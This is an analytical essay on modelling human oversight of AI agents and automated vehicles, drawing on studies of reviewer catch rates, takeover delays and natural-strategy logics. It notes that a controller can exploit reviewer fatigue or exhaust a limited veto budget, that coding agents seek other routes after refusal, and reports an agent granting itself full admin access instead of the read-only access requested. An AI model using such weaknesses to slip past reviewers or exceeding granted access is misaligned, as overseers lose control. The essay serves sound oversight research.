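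*ATL*AS* (2025) presents a model checker for ATL*, a more expressive version of ATL, that outperforms an established member of the MCMAS family. In the paper's experiments, checking finite courses of events was considerably more efficient than checking infinite ones. An approval process with a fixed limit on repeated proposals always ends, so the limit makes the system easier to check and harder for a persistent controller to wear down.

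## Check the model against what operators can do

In a game tree, the operator has the same "refuse" branch whether they have ten minutes to think or half a second. A person can use that branch only if they are present, notice that something is wrong, act in time and can bear the consequences of refusing. The numerical comparison used invented probabilities for the first three: *a* for availability, *r* for recognition and *t* for timing. It also assumed that operators always stop an action they recognise as dangerous. If they instead do so with probability *w*, for willingness, a harmful action causes harm with probability a(1 − rw) under an approval right, 1 − arw under a veto right and 1 − artw under an abort right.

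Measurements from published studies can replace some of the invented numbers. But few studies measure more than one of these quantities, and some measure only the product of two.

### What reviewers catch

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for replacing most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent with an automated check. 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in a permission prompt. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

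The 13.6% is an estimate of rw, not of r. Some testers may not have read the prompt, and others may have read it but not cared, since the code wasn't theirs. Asking them afterwards what they noticed would help distinguish these cases. The experiment can't provide an estimate of a, because every tester was at the screen.

If we replace the earlier 0.8 with 0.136 and keep the other assumptions, harm follows in 77.8% of cases under the approval right, 87.8% under the veto right and 92.7% under the abort right. The ranking is unchanged, but the approval right stops only about 22% of harmful actions, and it stops nearly half of those because nobody was there to answer.

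The fall from 17% to 5% also gives the controller a reason to wait, because the operator is less likely to refuse a harmful proposal that comes after fifty harmless ones.

The results also bear on the earlier assumption that two reviewers make independent mistakes, because the testers caught a smaller share of the commands that the automated check missed. They refused nearly 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check stopped alone.

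In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied recognition more closely by having 36 participants each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality. They found and repaired 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator's sincere claim to be sure is therefore weak evidence that they checked properly.

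This figure may be too low for an approval right, because participants had to repair the defect, while an approver only has to refuse. It may also be too high, because participants had nothing else to do. Tasks in which participants resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Participants probably spent some of the extra time on repairs, but five extra minutes on each of 300 daily requests would add up to 25 hours a day.

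Participants also recognised silent defects more often right after a visible failure. They resolved 12 of 24 when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two, though the second group is tiny. A company that tests its operators the day after an incident should still expect them to do better than usual.

### Whether anyone is reviewing, and whether they will say no

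According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, as when a routine-looking command runs a script that could contain anything. The reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. In the tree, switching off the prompts is a choice at GRANT, not at REVIEW.

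Some systems give no one a REVIEW point. *When Should Users Check* (2025) reports that current agents typically run a task from start to finish and let the user inspect only the final result.

Willingness is harder to measure. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence that they are unwilling to refuse, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are able to say no. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people reported using "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. These reports explain why w might be low but don't give its value, and neither study measures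 what happens to an operator who refuses too often.

Some evidence supports abort rights. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. Ending a task also loses any useful work the agent would have done. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

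### Intervening in time

In the abort-window formula, n − L − D, D is the time before the operator acts and L is the time the intervention takes to work. The best measurements of both come from research on drivers who take over from automated cars.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Most distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so a modeller who sets D to the mean will treat many drivers as able to take over in time when they weren't. Warning drivers much earlier doesn't fully solve this, because they may take the warning for a false alarm.

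Some warnings come too late for almost anyone to act on. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. With an average reaction time of 2.72 seconds, n − L − D is negative even if steering works instantly, so a driver who relied on the warning had the right to intervene but too little time to use it.

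In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested a less hopeless case in a simulator. Participants were reading a text while an automated car drove at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle, and the car gave the driver eight seconds' warning. Two faster cars were approaching in the other lane. The driver could pull out between them, slow down and pull out behind them, or brake to a stop. Of the 113 drivers analysed, 63 avoided a collision.

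In a game tree, all 50 drivers had a winning move when the warning sounded, so all 50 are counterfactually responsible. Yet 44% of them failed to make such a move. That percentage isn't an estimate for ordinary roads, because the researchers adapted a scenario in which 59% of an earlier group had crashed. But it does show that having a winning move doesn't mean a driver would probably have managed to make it.

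*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides evidence about L from 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. It examines 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average margin reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. An intervention can therefore be under way while the danger is still growing, and a model with L = 0 leaves this out. The recordings contain only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often drivers failed to intervene.

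| Study | What it can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | recognition multiplied by willingness, for someone at the screen | either factor alone; delay |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | recognition (roughly), with no deadline | availability; willingness to refuse under pressure |
| Schnebelen and colleagues | success rate after an eight-second warning in one hard scenario | success rate in ordinary driving |
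| Wang and Zhou | how long danger keeps growing after a takeover | how often nobody takes over |

A modeller shouldn't copy these figures into a different system, because braking takes seconds and reading a contract takes much longer. The tail of slow responses and the decline over a session are more likely to appear in other systems too, and a company can measure both by planting harmless test cases among the requests its operators handle.

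### Strategies simple enough for a person to follow

Even an operator with enough time may need a plan that is too complicated to carry out. In *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano point out that game logics usually allow any function from states to moves as a strategy, while people are bad at executing complex plans and unlikely to think of them. They instead define a *natural strategy* as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule covers every remaining case. The strategy's complexity is the number of symbols in its conditions. The formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩^≤k φ means that the operator has a strategy of complexity at most k that guarantees φ.

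Here is an invented example. A proposal is harmful if it sends secret data outside the company, or if it deletes files that have no backup. Every other proposal is useful, and the screen shows all four facts: whether the data is secret, whether it goes outside, whether files are deleted and whether there is a backup. This list avoids both HARM and LOST:

1. If the data is secret *and* goes outside, refuse.
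2. If there is a backup, approve.
3. If the proposal deletes files, refuse.
4. In every other case, approve.

Its complexity is 6, with three symbols for the first condition and one for each of the others. Five symbols aren't enough, because the list has to mention all four facts and end with a catch-all. That leaves no room for the "and", and no list of single-fact rules works. An operator can therefore avoid both mistakes with k = 6 but not with k = 5.

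The verdict on HARM alone doesn't change, because "always refuse" has complexity 1, so limiting operators to simple rules doesn't solve the blanket-refusal problem.

The choice of basic facts matters as much as the value of k. If the modeller adds a fact called "dangerous", the rules "if dangerous, refuse; otherwise approve" have a complexity of only 2, however hard the danger is to see. The conditions should use only what the operator can read on the screen. *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information*, by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, extends the approach to agents who can't see the whole state.

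In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) add a budget that never refills, and every action uses a fixed amount of it. This can change the verdict on HARM itself. Suppose an operator with a veto right has 50 units of effort for the day, and each refusal takes one unit because it needs a written justification. As with the operator who had only two refusals, a controller that keeps proposing harmful actions will eventually get one through. Under an approval right, the operator could still prevent all harm, because silence counts as refusal and takes no effort.

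Software can check such formulas. *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) adds a tool for natural strategies to VITAMIN, and the later paper does the same for its version with budgets. The check takes polynomial time when k and the budget are fixed. Someone still has to choose k, and a single value may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on and a fixed limit on complexity can't represent that decline.

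### The moral crumple zone

Some critics would see the 50 drivers who crashed as a warning about the whole approach. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) discuss this alongside the "liability sink", in which legal liability falls on the nearest human, often because that person is the easiest to sue. In one of their examples, the death of Elaine Herzberg, they accept that the safety driver was negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber.

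The ability test can encourage this because it identifies an operator who could have refused, while the people who chose the alarm, the staffing and the 300 requests a day may not appear in the tree.

Defenders of formal models can reply that a model that includes real delays can also protect the operator. A manual may tell drivers to take over immediately when asked, and after a crash the manufacturer can quote it. But an investigator who has to write down n, L and D will find that a half-second warning leaves no useful time, so a driver who relied on it could not have prevented the crash. Porter and colleagues make a similar case for their diagrams of who is responsible for what. They ask whether each role is practically achievable with the person's abilities and support, and whether it conflicts with the person's other duties. Before holding someone morally responsible, they also ask whether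 that person could practically have acted differently and could reasonably have foreseen the result.

This is a good reply for rights that are completely empty, provided the numbers are set honestly. A company that sets D to zero will get a model that looks precise but wrongly puts the blame on the driver. The reply is weaker for the eight-second warning, because those drivers had time to act and more than half of them succeeded. A positive result from the ability test should therefore come with the success rate of people in the same position. Even that rate doesn't settle what one individual could have done. Schnebelen and colleagues predicted who would crash with about 71% accuracy from drivers' spatial memory, hand-eye coordination and annual mileage, so some drivers probably had much better chances than others.

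### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers think that the power to stop a system is the wrong thing to look for, or at least not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, write mainly about weapons but intend their account to apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't control if the human lacks information or options, for example if the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions:

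- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing.* It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation.

A system can fail the tracking condition even when its operator has a perfect stop button. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it. Harm was preventable, but Claude's choice didn't follow the reason behind the request. Conversely, a fire sprinkler meets the tracking condition because it responds to the right fact for the right reason, even if nobody in the building can stop it in time.

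Game trees help little with tracking, because they list the moves open to the controller but not what would lead it to choose one. An engineer has to test that separately, by changing the facts or the instructions and checking whether the controller's choice changes as it should.

Tracing is closer to the requirement that a procedure be gap-free, except that the responsible agent must be human. When there is a veto right and a message is lost, the controller is the only agent counterfactually responsible for the harm. The model therefore has no gap for that outcome, but because the controller isn't human, the tracing condition isn't met until the modeller can identify a responsible person, such as the designer who let silence count as consent. Naming the operator just to satisfy the condition would create another crumple zone.

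### Checking somebody else's model

A reader who receives a finished model, with a verdict about an operator, can test it with these questions:

- *Inaction.* What happens if the operator does nothing? Does the tree distinguish an operator who ignored a request from one who never received it or had switched the prompts off?
- *Delay.* How long do slow operators take, as opposed to average ones? How long does the intervention take to work after that?
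- *Knowledge.* Which harmful proposals look the same on the operator's screen as useful ones? Would the operator need a rule too complicated to follow?
- *Enforcement.* Does a refusal end the matter? *Let the Agent Do It* notes that coding agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so the tree may need to continue.
- *Cost of refusal.* What useful work does a refusal block, and what does it cost the operator in time, targets or standing with a manager?
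- *Evidence.* Who measured each number, on which people, and at what point in their working day? If nobody has measured it, does the verdict survive both a high and a low guess?
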